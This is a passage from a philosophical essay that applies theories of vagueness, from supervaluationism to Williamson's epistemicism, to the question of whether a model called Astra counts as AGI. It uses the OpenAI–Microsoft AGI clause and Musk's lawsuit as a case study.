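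| Hassabis | "Pretty much any" cognitive task people can do | Indeterminate: it has gaps, and "pretty much" allows some | Probably not |
| Bach | Much better learning from much less data and computing | Fails | Already clear |

"Not tested" and "indeterminate" are different verdicts. If nobody has compared Astra with the median skilled adult, it is at most a relative borderline case, which a large enough study could settle. An indeterminate case would remain unsettled even after the study. The Hassabis row comes closest to being indeterminate, because several of the gaps are already known and the difficulty is deciding how many gaps "pretty much" permits. The charter's verdict could also be indeterminate, for example if Astra did better than people at 51% of jobs but only 47% of working hours.

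The table is only a rough model of what supervaluationists need, because their precisifications are exact, whereas every definition in the table except perhaps Bach's could be made exact in several ways. A strict supervaluationist would replace each row with a group of exact definitions. Astra would meet every definition in some groups, none in others, and only some in the rest.

### What comes out true

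Suppose for now that all seven definitions are admissible. Astra meets at least one and fails at least one, so "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false. Tests on the other five could not change this, because the sentence is true only if Astra meets all seven definitions and false only if it meets none. If Astra is the best candidate so far, Huang's "AGI has arrived" is also neither true nor false, unless every admissible definition had already been met by some other system. Marcus would be wrong to call Huang's claim false, but he could still object that Huang had no grounds for making it.

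"AGI has arrived or it has not" is supertrue because one half or the other is true under any exact definition. The first half is true under Agüera y Arcas's definition and the second under Bach's. The sentence is fairly uninformative, though, since it would have been just as true in 1950.

To analyse Brockman's remark about the previous model, Astra and the next one, suppose that "AGI" has three admissible precisifications. Suppose also that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was the first model to satisfy the loosest, Astra was the first to satisfy the middle one, and its successor will be the first to satisfy the strictest. Once the successor is out, "one of these three releases was the first AGI" is supertrue, because it is true under each precisification. But "Astra was the first AGI" is true under only one of them, so it has no truth value, and the same goes for the other two models.

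"Some release was the first AGI" is supertrue only once some release satisfies even the strictest admissible precisification of "AGI". In September 2026 no release had clearly done that, so the sentence was not yet supertrue, although it may become so.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. They say that if some release was the first, it must have been one in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection as a question of honesty: the supervaluationist asserts that there is a sharp threshold but, when pressed, adds that he doesn't mean there really is one. A promise may make the position less strange. If a man promises a friend one of his two bicycles, he owes her a bicycle, but until he picks one, it isn't right to say of either bicycle that he owes her that one. The comparison is imperfect because he can settle the matter by choosing, while no single person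 can choose a definition for all English speakers.

### Links between borderline cases

Supervaluationism has an advantage when a sentence mentions several borderline cases together. If OpenAI released a version of Astra that was slightly better in every respect, nobody who understands "AGI" would call Astra AGI and deny that the new version is. Fine called such links penumbral connections and required admissible precisifications to respect them. A precisification that counted Astra as AGI but not the better version would therefore be inadmissible.

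"If Astra is AGI, so is the improved copy" is therefore supertrue, even if neither half has a truth value. "Astra is AGI and the copy is not" is false because it is false under every admissible precisification.

Degree theorists have trouble getting this result. Suppose "Astra is AGI" is true to degree 0.50 and "the copy is AGI" to degree 0.52. On the usual rules, the negation of the second is true to degree 0.48, and a conjunction is as true as its less true part. "Astra is AGI and the copy is not" is then true to degree 0.48, though it ought to be absurd.

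For the same reason, whatever matches an AGI in every relevant respect is an AGI. But definitions differ on which respects are relevant. Two systems could have the same abilities even if one learned them from a thousandth of the data. OpenAI's charter gives no reason to treat them differently, whereas Bach might call only one of them AGI. When each of two systems is better in some way, like the broad system and the reliable one in the previous section, neither being AGI guarantees that the other is, so some precisifications can count one as AGI and some the other.

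### The trouble with "definitely"

So far supervaluationists have kept every theorem of classical logic, but they lose something when they add a word, "definitely", for their own notion of clear truth. A system is definitely AGI if it is AGI under every admissible precisification. Suppose that Astra is a borderline case.

If "Astra is AGI" is supertrue, then "Astra is definitely AGI" is supertrue too. For supervaluationists truth is supertruth, so the argument "Astra is AGI, therefore Astra is definitely AGI" can never lead from a truth to something untrue. It is valid, in other words. Classical logicians have several rules for building on a valid argument, and here they give bad results:

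- Conditional proof turns a valid argument "A, therefore B" into the truth "if A, then B". But "if Astra is AGI, it is definitely AGI" is false under a generous precisification, where Astra is AGI without being definitely so.
- Contraposition turns the same argument into "not B, therefore not A". But it is true that Astra is not definitely AGI, and it is not true that Astra is not AGI.
- Reductio ad absurdum lets one reject an assumption that leads to a contradiction. Given that Astra is not definitely AGI, assuming that it is AGI leads to one, so the rule would again imply that Astra is not AGI.
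- Argument by cases starts from "Astra is AGI or it is not". Either half implies that Astra is definitely AGI or definitely not AGI, so there would be no borderline cases at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Timothy Williamson with the objection that supervaluationists must give up contraposition, conditional proof and reductio. Williamson, an epistemicist, finds this unacceptable, especially in a theory whose supporters say it preserves classical logic.

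The damage is confined to arguments that contain "definitely" or a similar term, so it does not affect an engineer reasoning about Astra's scores. But philosophers need the word to say what a borderline case is. Keefe therefore repairs the rules. If B follows from A, one may conclude "if definitely A, then B", which in our example gives the harmless "if Astra is definitely AGI, then it is definitely AGI".

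Other supervaluationists redefine validity, calling an argument valid if its conclusion is true under every precisification that makes its premises true. This restores all the classical rules. The step from "AGI" to "definitely AGI" is no longer valid, because it fails under the generous precisification. Awkwardly, validity now depends on truth under a precisification, which was not supposed to be real truth. This still seems the most natural of the three replies, since hardly anyone who thinks Astra just about qualifies would infer that it definitely does.

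The word "true" raises a similar problem. The logician Alfred Tarski held that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If we apply this to "AGI has arrived", and add that AGI either has arrived or has not, it follows that the sentence is either true or false. Supervaluationists usually answer by distinguishing two notions of truth: one that obeys Tarski's principle and is as vague as the sentence itself, and supertruth, which does not obey it. They then have to explain why supertruth deserves to be called truth, and Williamson thinks they can't.

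### Sharpenings of one meaning, or several meanings?

The most important objection in Astra's case is that the seven definitions may not be precisifications of one meaning. Bach's standard and the charter probably are not, because they differ on clear cases as well as borderline ones. A machine that did every job better than any person, without supervision, but had to read the whole Internet first would clearly be AGI under the charter but clearly not under Bach's standard.

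In a newsletter on Mondaq, a chief executive who also researches AGI distinguishes four thresholds that he thinks people confuse: reasoning, acting in the world, having an inner life, and taking part in social and moral life. He finds that AI has reached only the first. If all four were admissible precisifications of "AGI", "AGI has arrived" could not become true until a machine had an inner life, and he admits that there is no direct test for one.

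Another sign of ambiguity is that a single sentence can use a word in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Scrooge walking along the bank on his way to the bank. Similarly, one can say that Agüera y Arcas has had AGI since 2022 and Bach is still waiting for AGI. If a word is merely vague, one has to keep to one interpretation throughout.

A supervaluationist might answer that it doesn't matter whether "AGI" is vague or ambiguous. David Lewis thought of a vague word as an extremely ambiguous one, with many precise meanings close together, and he counted an ambiguous sentence as true if it is true on all of its meanings. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich 2026) also applies the theory to both. Its example is a nineteenth-century court case in New York, in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 from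 a fisherman for inspecting three casks of whale oil. If "fish" can mean either any sea creature or only what zoologists call fish, then "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false. The court still had to decide whether the man owed the money, and it adopted the everyday meaning, under which he did.

But the philosopher Michael Tye objected that a sentence isn't disambiguated just because it would be true on any disambiguation. We usually resolve an ambiguous sentence by asking the speaker what he meant, and Huang could have told us. "AGI has arrived" would then lack a truth value because he hadn't said what he meant, and he could have fixed that with one more sentence, which is not possible with a real borderline case.

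It seems better to fix the meaning first and then look for precisifications. If Huang meant the charter's definition, the admissible precisifications are the various ways of counting "most work" and measuring autonomy. Nobody has tested Astra against them, so "Astra is AGI" could be supertrue, false or neither. The table gave a definite result earlier only because it had at least one clear pass and one clear failure. The failure comes from Bach, who seems to mean something else by "AGI". One pass comes from Agüera y Arcas, whose definition also covers the chatbots of 2022. The other comes from a Forrester stage that requires competence in only one domain, although Forrester's own definition of AGI says "across domains". Without those rows, nobody knows which of the three verdicts is right.

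### Who decides which definitions count?

This makes the choice of admissible definitions very important. Under a rule of unanimity, a single absurdly strict definition prevents "AGI has arrived" from being true however good the machines become, and a single absurdly loose one prevents it from being false. Adding definitions can create truth-value gaps but never close them, so a list that includes everyone's favourite would leave the sentence neither true nor false for decades.

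The parties to the dispute about Astra were in effect arguing over which definitions of AGI were admissible. Forrester complained that several of Marcus's ten tasks looked more like superintelligence, an ability beyond that of any person, and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Marcus thought that a company was trying to settle a scientific question by decree. Brockman was willing to let readers decide, which would make each reader's definition admissible for that reader and leave them nothing to disagree about.

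Several of them also had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips, Forrester sells advice on preparing for AGI, and Marcus has a bet on his list. These interests do not make any of them wrong, but they do make it unwise to let any one of them choose the definitions. Betting contracts that pay out if OpenAI announces AGI more or less let OpenAI choose the definition.

For supervaluationists, a definition is inadmissible if it misclassifies a case that is clear in ordinary usage, as judged by competent speakers. This rules out any definition that a chess computer satisfies. It also rules out one that requires a machine to be better at everything than every person who will ever live, because a merely brilliant all-rounder would fail it. The charter's condition is performing "most" valuable work, but Fortune gives it as "all". A system that outperforms people in 95% of jobs would be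 a clear case of AGI under the charter's wording and a clear non-case under Fortune's, so the two versions can't both be admissible.

Between those extremes, usage does not settle which definitions are admissible. Competent speakers differ on whether a machine needs a body, or has to keep learning after its release, to count as AGI, so "admissible" is vague too. Keefe accepts this higher-order vagueness and says that supervaluationists have to describe vague language in a language that is itself vague. If she is right, it can be unclear whether "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false.

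### True on at least one definition

Subvaluationists use the same list of precisifications, but they count a sentence as true if it is true under at least one of them, and false if it is false under at least one. A borderline sentence is then both true and false. On the list of seven, Huang was right that AGI had arrived, and so was anyone who denied it.

This is less strange than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2011 experiments in which ordinary speakers were as willing to say that a term both applies and doesn't apply to a borderline case as to say that it does neither. "Well, it is and it isn't" would be a natural thing to say about Astra.

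The subvaluationist still does not have to accept an outright contradiction. "AGI has arrived and it has not" is false under every precisification, so it is false and not also true. But "AGI has arrived" and "AGI has not arrived" are each true, so joining two truths with "and" does not always produce a truth.

Even modus ponens fails if a sentence counts as true whenever at least one definition makes it true. "Astra is AGI" is true under a loose definition. "If Astra is AGI, then a spam filter is AGI" is true under a strict one, because in classical logic an "if" sentence with a false first half is true. But the conclusion that a spam filter is AGI is false under all the rival definitions. Subvaluationists can use this to block the heap paradox, which depends on thousands of uses of modus ponens, but most people would rather accept that some sentences have no truth value than give up the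 rule.

### Why unanimity?

Majority rule seems a sensible compromise between "all" and "at least one", and Brockman spoke of "most people's AGI threshold". List and colleagues examined the choice of rule using judgment aggregation, a theory of how courts and committees can combine their members' opinions.

Majority rule can produce contradictions. Suppose AGI must be both broad enough and autonomous enough. Under definition A, Astra is both. Under B it is only broad enough, and under C only autonomous enough. Two of the three definitions make Astra broad enough and two make it autonomous enough, but two also deny that it is both, so majority rule would imply that Astra meets each requirement and that it doesn't meet both.

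List and colleagues therefore set out five conditions on any rule that turns verdicts from several perspectives into one overall verdict:

- The rule works for every combination of consistent and complete verdicts.
- Whatever follows logically from overall truths is also an overall truth.
- If all the perspectives give the same verdict on every sentence, that is the overall verdict.
- Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on the verdicts on that sentence, and not on the verdicts on others.
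- Every perspective makes a difference to the overall verdict in at least some situation.

They prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that satisfies all five. A group of perspectives is decisive if a sentence is true overall whenever it is true under exactly those perspectives. The conditions imply that the same groups are decisive for every sentence. Suppose one sentence is true under exactly the perspectives in one decisive group, and another sentence under exactly those in a second. Both sentences are true overall, so the two joined by "and" must be true overall. The joint sentence is true only under the perspectives that belong to both groups, so this overlap must also be decisive. Repeatedly taking overlaps leads to a smallest decisive group, and perspectives outside it never matter. Since every perspective has to matter sometimes, the smallest group contains them all, so a sentence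 is true overall only if it is true under every perspective.

Replacing the second condition with its mirror image gives subvaluationism. The mirror image says that a sentence is untrue if its negation follows from the negations of the untrue sentences. For example, if neither "AGI has arrived" nor "AGI has not arrived" is true, then "it has or it has not" shouldn't be true either. Supervaluationists break this condition, and subvaluationists break the original one because they don't always let two truths be joined with "and". Choosing between the theories therefore means choosing which condition to keep.

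The theorem is a good reply to the objection that the supervaluationists' rule is arbitrary, but it depends on its conditions, and the fourth is open to doubt. A committee might take a majority vote on breadth and another on autonomy, then deduce from the results whether Astra is AGI. With definitions A, B and C, it would declare Astra AGI, although Astra is AGI under only one of the three. This method is consistent, and some courts reason in this way. Another alternative is strong Kleene logic, which works out the truth value of an "or" sentence from its parts. In that logic, "AGI has arrived or it has not" has no truth value when its parts have none.

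The theorem also doesn't determine which perspectives belong on the list. Without the fifth condition, some smaller group of perspectives may have all the influence, and the rule is still unanimity within that group. The mathematics doesn't determine whether that group includes Marcus's tasks or Forrester's stages.

List and colleagues also show that no rule can make every sentence either true or false, never both or neither, and still satisfy their other conditions. If one drops the requirement that every perspective matters, the only way to do it is to let a single perspective determine everything. In the case of AGI, one exact definition would have to be correct even if nobody could tell which, and this is what epistemicists believe.

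## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft: a sharp line nobody could find

From 2019 until 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, had an agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI had built AGI. The lawyers on both sides therefore had good reason to want an exact boundary for "AGI".

### How the clause changed

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license even pre-AGI technology if doing so went against its mission.

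OpenAI did not announce at that point who would decide when AGI had arrived. By November 2023, it had stated on its website that the six-member board of its non-profit parent would decide. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system the board judged to be AGI. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’*, Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago Law School described the arrangement as unusual but saw no legal obstacle. He thought it could lead to a "big dispute", because the non-profit's mission might conflict with Microsoft's profits.

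By then the companies had apparently agreed on a very different test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

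On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms under which it would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came earlier. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI.

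In a joint statement of February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for determining it, but they did not give the definition. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* treats the phrase about progress as an apparent reference to the AGI clause, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. Neither company said so, but he seems to be right, since the payments and the licence now end on calendar dates. Microsoft therefore presumably lost nothing under the contract when Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived.

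### Musk asks a court to decide

In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board in 2018, sued the company. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, alleged that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore lay outside Microsoft's licence. He cited its exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on a test for sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early "(yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. He asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" (Freethink, *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*).

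This evidence was weak, because an incomplete AGI is not yet AGI, and passing exams is not the same as outperforming people at most paid work. Musk's lawyers had described AGI more loosely, as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 came much closer to that description than to the charter's, so some of the argument's force came from the ambiguity of "AGI".

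Musk also accepted that, for the purposes of the licence, the board would determine whether OpenAI had attained AGI. This could mean that the licence ends when AGI exists and the board's job is to find out whether it does, in which case the board could be mistaken and a court could correct it. Or it could mean that the licence ends when the board decides that AGI exists, much as a goal counts in football when the referee awards it. In that case, GPT-4 could have been AGI and still have been covered by Microsoft's licence. Musk argued that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hand-picked a new board that was "ill equipped by design" to judge independently.

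No court answered the question. Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). In May 2026 a jury of nine found that he had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts the cut-off dates for the three claims between August 2021 and August 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the jurors did not need to decide whether it was AGI. Musk said he would appeal. Even if he succeeds, the clause that made GPT-4's status matter to Microsoft is apparently gone.

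### The argument from bivalence

Had the judge reached the question, she would have had to answer yes or no. Epistemicists think that one of those answers would have been correct. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) contains the best-known argument for this, and it needs only Tarski's principle about truth and a matching one about falsity. Applied to a possible borderline case, they are:

- "Astra is AGI" is true if and only if Astra is AGI.
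- "Astra is AGI" is false if and only if Astra is not AGI.

Suppose that the sentence is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first principle implies that Astra is not AGI. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that Astra is not AGI. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who says that a particular sentence is neither true nor false contradicts himself.

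There are several responses to this argument, each with a drawback. Supervaluationists deny that the first principle holds for supertruth, which has the problem already described. Degree theorists can tolerate the contradiction. If "Astra is AGI" is true to degree 0.5, then on the usual rules "Astra is AGI and it is not" is also true to degree 0.5, though most people would expect a contradiction to be completely false. Intuitionists can accept every step and still not accept bivalence. The argument rules out saying that the sentence is neither true nor false, but concluding that it is true or false requires cancelling a double negation, which intuitionistic logic does not allow.

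Another way to avoid the contradiction is to hold that people use "AGI" too confusedly for "Astra is AGI" to express a claim. Williamson's principles apply only to sentences that express one, so this sentence could then lack a truth value without contradiction. But "a pocket calculator is AGI" would express no claim either, though it seems plainly false, and Marcus and Huang would have had nothing to disagree about.

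The argument gets its force from the plainness of the two principles and the success of classical logic everywhere else. Williamson thinks we should not give up classical logic merely because a sharp boundary is hard to believe in. The argument does not show where the boundary is, or how "AGI" could have acquired one.

### How usage could fix an unknown line

Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, reject Williamson's epistemicism but quote it at length, including his account of where boundaries come from. He assumes that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, so two communities that used "thin" in exactly the same way in the same circumstances would mean the same by it. It doesn't follow that anybody can work out the meaning from the use. Williamson denies that there is a formula for doing so, and in particular that the boundary lies where a majority of speakers stop agreeing.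 He wrote that meaning may depend on use "in an unsurveyably chaotic way".

The average height of everyone alive at this second is a rough parallel. Billions of individual heights determine it, and nobody could measure them all in time. The line for a vague word is even harder to find, because we also don't know how to combine the facts that determine it.

One objection is that usage might not settle the question, because people's use of the term could be evenly balanced between calling a system AGI and not doing so. Williamson replies that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because a sentence is true only if usage makes it true and is otherwise false. If usage is balanced, the sentence "this system is AGI" is therefore false, and the system is not AGI.

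This tie-breaker gives odd results with pairs of opposite words. If usage is balanced between "thick" and "thin" for some plank, the rule makes both words false of it, which is tolerable because a plank can be neither. But Microsoft's licence covered "pre-AGI technology", so if the rule made both "AGI" and "pre-AGI" false of a system, that system would have fallen outside the licence without being AGI. An epistemicist can answer that "pre-AGI" just means "not yet AGI", so the rule applies only to "AGI", and the result also settles whether "pre-AGI" is true. That works here, but it requires knowing which word in a pair is the basic one.

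People may also object that if "AGI" had an exact boundary, those who understood the word would know where it was. Williamson replies that understanding a word takes only "complete induction into a practice". A person can speak English well without knowing every consequence of how English speakers talk, just as a good driver need not know how traffic jams form in her city.

Sorensen's *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001) explains the ignorance differently. He thinks that a borderline statement is true or false although nothing in the world makes it so. An investigator could therefore not find out which it is, even with complete records of how people use "AGI". This answers the objection to epistemicism that usage is too thin to fix a line, because on his view usage does not have to fix it. Many readers will find a truth that nothing makes true even harder to believe in than a hidden boundary.

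### Margin for error

Williamson's own explanation of why nobody can know where the line falls is that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who looks at a tall tree and guesses that it is 20 metres high may be exactly right, but she doesn't know it, because her eyesight isn't good enough to distinguish 20 metres from 19.5. She can know that the tree is more than 10 metres high, because she could be off by several metres and still be right.

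With vague words, the error concerns the boundary rather than a quantity like the tree's height. If a few people had talked slightly differently, the meaning of "AGI" would have shifted slightly, and its boundary with it. Speakers could not have noticed, since nobody can survey the whole pattern of use. A person who calls a system just above the line "AGI" says something true, but she could easily have said something false with the same words and on the same grounds. She is right by luck, so she does not know that the system is AGI.

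Suppose that a single score from 0 to 100 captures everything relevant to being AGI, that a system is AGI if it scores at least 70, and that slight differences in how people use the term could easily have moved this hidden cutoff by up to 4 points either way. Somebody can know that a system is AGI only if it would still be AGI with 4 points fewer, so it must score at least 74. Likewise, somebody can know that a system is not AGI only if it scores below 66. A system scoring from 66 up to 74 either is AGI or is not, but nobody can know which.

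| Score | Is it AGI? | Can anyone know this? | Can anyone know that they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 65 | No | Yes | No |
| 68 | No | No | No |
| 71 | Yes | No | No |
| 75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column applies the same principle twice. For an expert to know that she knows a system is AGI, the system must score at least 78, which is 4 points above where knowledge begins. She could therefore know that a system scoring 75 is AGI without being able to know that she knows it. If Microsoft's lawyers asked how she could be sure, she would have no good answer, even though she was right and had good grounds. This also gives epistemicists an account of higher-order vagueness, since the edge of the region where knowledge is possible is also a line that nobody can locate.

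If the tests may misstate a score by 2 points, a system that measures 75 could have a true score of 73, so a panel would need a measured score of at least 76. Perfect tests would lower this to 74 but no further, because the remaining 4 points of margin come from the vagueness of "AGI".

The example also suggests why the sorites argument is so persuasive. At every score, if somebody knows that a system is AGI, then a system that scores a tenth of a point less is AGI too. Without the words "somebody knows that", this becomes the tolerance principle, which is false between 70 and 69.9. Epistemicists think we accept the tolerance principle because we confuse it with the first claim. We can never produce a counterexample to tolerance, because we would have to know that one of two almost identical systems is AGI and the other is not.

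If people had talked differently enough to put the cutoff at 72, the experts, who are speakers too, might have been slightly stricter. Williamson answers that each person's judgments follow the community's usage only loosely, because they depend on a tiny part of it and on the person's mood and circumstances. This is plausible for a few points of difference, but nobody knows how many points the margin covers, and the figure of 4 is made up.

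### What the panel would have verified

Under the October 2025 terms, the panel was to verify OpenAI's declaration, and a panel can verify only what is already true. Epistemicism fits this arrangement best, because OpenAI's declaration would be true or false when made, and the panel would try to find out which. It could succeed if the system scored 90, but at 71 all the experts might correctly vote yes without having verified anything. Adding experts would reduce mistakes about what the system can do, but none of them would know where the line is.

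A careful panel would therefore refuse to verify anything below 74. Suppose a contract simply ended payments "when AGI is reached", OpenAI earned $3 billion a month and paid Microsoft 20% of it, and its systems improved by one point a month. In the four months between 70 and 74, OpenAI would pay $2.4 billion that it did not owe, and nobody could ever know this. The actual terms avoided this problem because the payments lasted until the panel verified AGI, and a verification has a date. OpenAI described Microsoft's exclusive rights less carefully, as lasting "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". Unless the contract referred to the panel for these rights as well, an epistemicist would have to say that they would end on a day neither company could identify.

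A supervaluationist would say the declaration is neither true nor false of a borderline system. A strict panel should again refuse to verify it, and should also refuse to verify its negation. Experts who had to answer yes or no would be choosing one precisification for the purposes of the contract. That is legitimate if both sides have agreed to give them that power, as when people let a panel settle a forecasting question. But machine learning experts have no special skill in making this choice, and someone who understood what the two companies had wanted from the clause might do it better. A supervaluationist would also want the criteria published in advance, and the companies had published none.

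A degree theorist could let the panel report that the declaration was true to degree 0.6, say, but under the published terms payments would either continue in full or stop. The companies could have agreed to reduce payments in proportion, so that a revenue share of 20% fell to 8% at degree 0.6. A small disagreement among the experts would then have changed the payments slightly instead of deciding whether they continued at all. Contextualists would ask whether the negotiators' standard applied or that of the panel when it met, possibly years later.

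The panel would have had some use on any of these views. OpenAI gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so it made sense to give neither the final decision. The panel's independence would have addressed that bias, but its experts would have been just as uncertain about a borderline system as the companies were.

### A hundred billion dollars

The reported profit test is much more precise than any of the definitions in the previous section, because accountants can add up profits. It is still somewhat imprecise, because it concerned the ability to generate about $100 billion, and someone would have to judge what a system could earn, over how many years and at what prices. Even so, two accountants would be far more likely to agree on this than two AI researchers would be on "most economically valuable work".

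But profits depend on much besides the machine. If a competitor released an equally good system and prices halved, the first system might stop passing the test without losing any ability. A narrow program that only chose advertisements could pass, while a machine that did all intellectual work better than anyone might never pass if its owner gave it away to everybody. Because the test misclassifies clear cases in both directions, a supervaluationist could not count it as an admissible way of making "AGI" exact. It stipulates a new meaning for the word. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* makes much the same point in its title.

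The test was quite sensible as a commercial term. OpenAI had limited what its early investors could earn, and the test let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay those investors all it had promised them. The parties could have written this without mentioning AGI, but they would then have lost the connection with OpenAI's mission, which is about AGI and not investors' returns.

### Can so new a word have a sharp line?

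It is hard to believe that "heap" has an exact boundary, even after centuries of use by millions of people, and harder to believe that "AGI" does, since the term is a few decades old and few people used it until recently. Even OpenAI has not kept to the definition in its charter, and has described AGI in three other ways. Its 2019 announcement of the partnership with Microsoft describes a system that masters fields "to the world-expert level", and more of them than any one person could. *Our vision for the future of AGI* mentions systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In a court filing against Musk in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) required only "the ability to outperform humans", without specifying at what.

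A system that did all routine paid work better than people but was not a world expert in anything would clearly be AGI under the charter and clearly not be AGI under the 2019 description. It is hard to see how such inconsistent usage could pick out one number between 0 and 100.

Part of the objection is that "AGI" is ambiguous, and an epistemicist can grant that. If the word has four meanings, it can have four exact lines, and the contract presumably used one of them. The rest of the objection is that even one of these meanings has had too little use to be exact. By the tie-breaker, if usage doesn't settle whether a wide range of systems are AGI, then none of them are, and AGI begins only where usage starts to support the word. Microsoft would then have kept its rights throughout the disputed range. But "where usage starts to support the word" sounds as vague as "AGI", and the epistemicist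 can only insist that it is an exact place, as he must for "heap". The objection makes an existing difficulty more vivid, but I doubt that it adds a new kind of difficulty.

Facts outside usage might supply the boundary instead. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing that gold atoms have 79 protons, yet that number separates gold from everything that looks like it. In *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, Weatherson points out that competent speakers need not know what makes a word apply. His example is the share of income that a person with his standard of living has a duty to give to charity. Giving one per cent is obligatory and giving a hundred per cent is not. A secular philosopher may think there is no exact figure in between, while a believer thinks God has one in mind, and both understand "obligatory".

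The natural place for "AGI" to have a sharp line is the possible threshold at which AI research, like an epidemic, becomes self-sustaining. If that threshold exists, it would not matter that the word is new. But people who used "gold" meant that particular stuff, whatever it turned out to be, whereas OpenAI's definition is about paid work. Nothing in it suggests that the company meant "whatever important threshold turns out to be nearby". Researchers could also hope to find such a threshold by experiment, so it would give the word a sharp line, but not the unknowable one that epistemicists believe in.

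### Letting later speakers decide

Another reply is that what a word means now depends partly on how people go on to use it, a view the philosopher Henry Jackman has called temporal externalism. A 1982 story by Mark Wilson makes this less strange than it sounds. Islanders who have a word for birds see an aeroplane for the first time. They call it a bird if they first see it in the air, but not if they first find it on the ground. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have, and it seems unfair to accuse them of a mistake.

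On this view, a great deal of later usage would help determine what "AGI" means. Brockman has suggested that people may later date AGI to about the time of Astra. If they do, and if later usage counts, a declaration in 2026 would have been true when OpenAI made it. The view also explains why nobody could have known at the time that it was true.

It would have been little help to the panel, which could not know how people would use "AGI" in 2040. Contract lawyers also generally want to know what the parties meant when they signed, and the parties could not have meant something that depended on how later generations would use the word. Another risk is circularity. A panel verdict that ended a famous partnership would be widely reported, and many people would start to use "AGI" accordingly, so the panel would have helped to make its own verdict true. And later speakers may only change the word's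 meaning, in which case their usage is no evidence of what it meant in 2026.

### Could AI find the line?

Kerr and Scharp propose that the ignorance is temporary. On their view, which they call technological epistemicism, vagueness, or at least one kind of it, is ignorance of how people use words, and technology can reduce that ignorance. When Williamson wrote in 1994, it was safe to assume that nobody could survey how millions of people talk. Companies now record vast amounts of what people say and do, and machine learning can find patterns in it. Kerr and Scharp imagine an app, the Ultimate Dictionary, that a user points at a wall to learn whether it is mauve or lavender.

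They know that data alone would not be enough, because Williamson gave three other reasons for thinking the line unknowable. Slight changes in usage would move it, nobody knows how usage determines meaning, and usage is full of mistakes. They answer all three by arguing that he counted too many uses as relevant. Linguists test theories of meaning against a fairly narrow set of judgments, mainly about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or means the same as another. Somebody who mistakes a window for a door still accepts that if Heather broke the window, the window broke. Such judgments are stable, so slight differences in how people talk would not change what words mean, and the margin for error would no longer rule out knowing where the line is.

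This reply seems to gain stability by giving up sharpness. Everyone may agree that a system which outperforms people at most valuable work outperforms them at some valuable work. Such judgments help to fix what "most" means, but they leave the charter's borderline cases open. If only these broad patterns of usage matter, they are too coarse to place a cutoff at 70 instead of 71. If finer details also matter, the cutoff is fragile again and Williamson's argument still applies.

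Kerr and Scharp's best real example is the classification of plants. Programs trained on labelled pictures of leaves can identify some plants better than many experts. In their scenario, botanists know the genetics and biochemistry of an unidentified plant, but don't know that it is an orchid until a program classifies it as one. But botanists also have reasons for grouping plants that don't depend on anyone's labels, and they can check the program against those reasons. For AGI there are only the labels. A program trained on Agüera y Arcas's labels would count the chatbots of 2022 as AGI, and one trained on Bach's would not count Astra. A program trained on everyone's labels could show what share of speakers would call Astra AGI, but Williamson had already denied that the boundary lies wherever the majority puts it.

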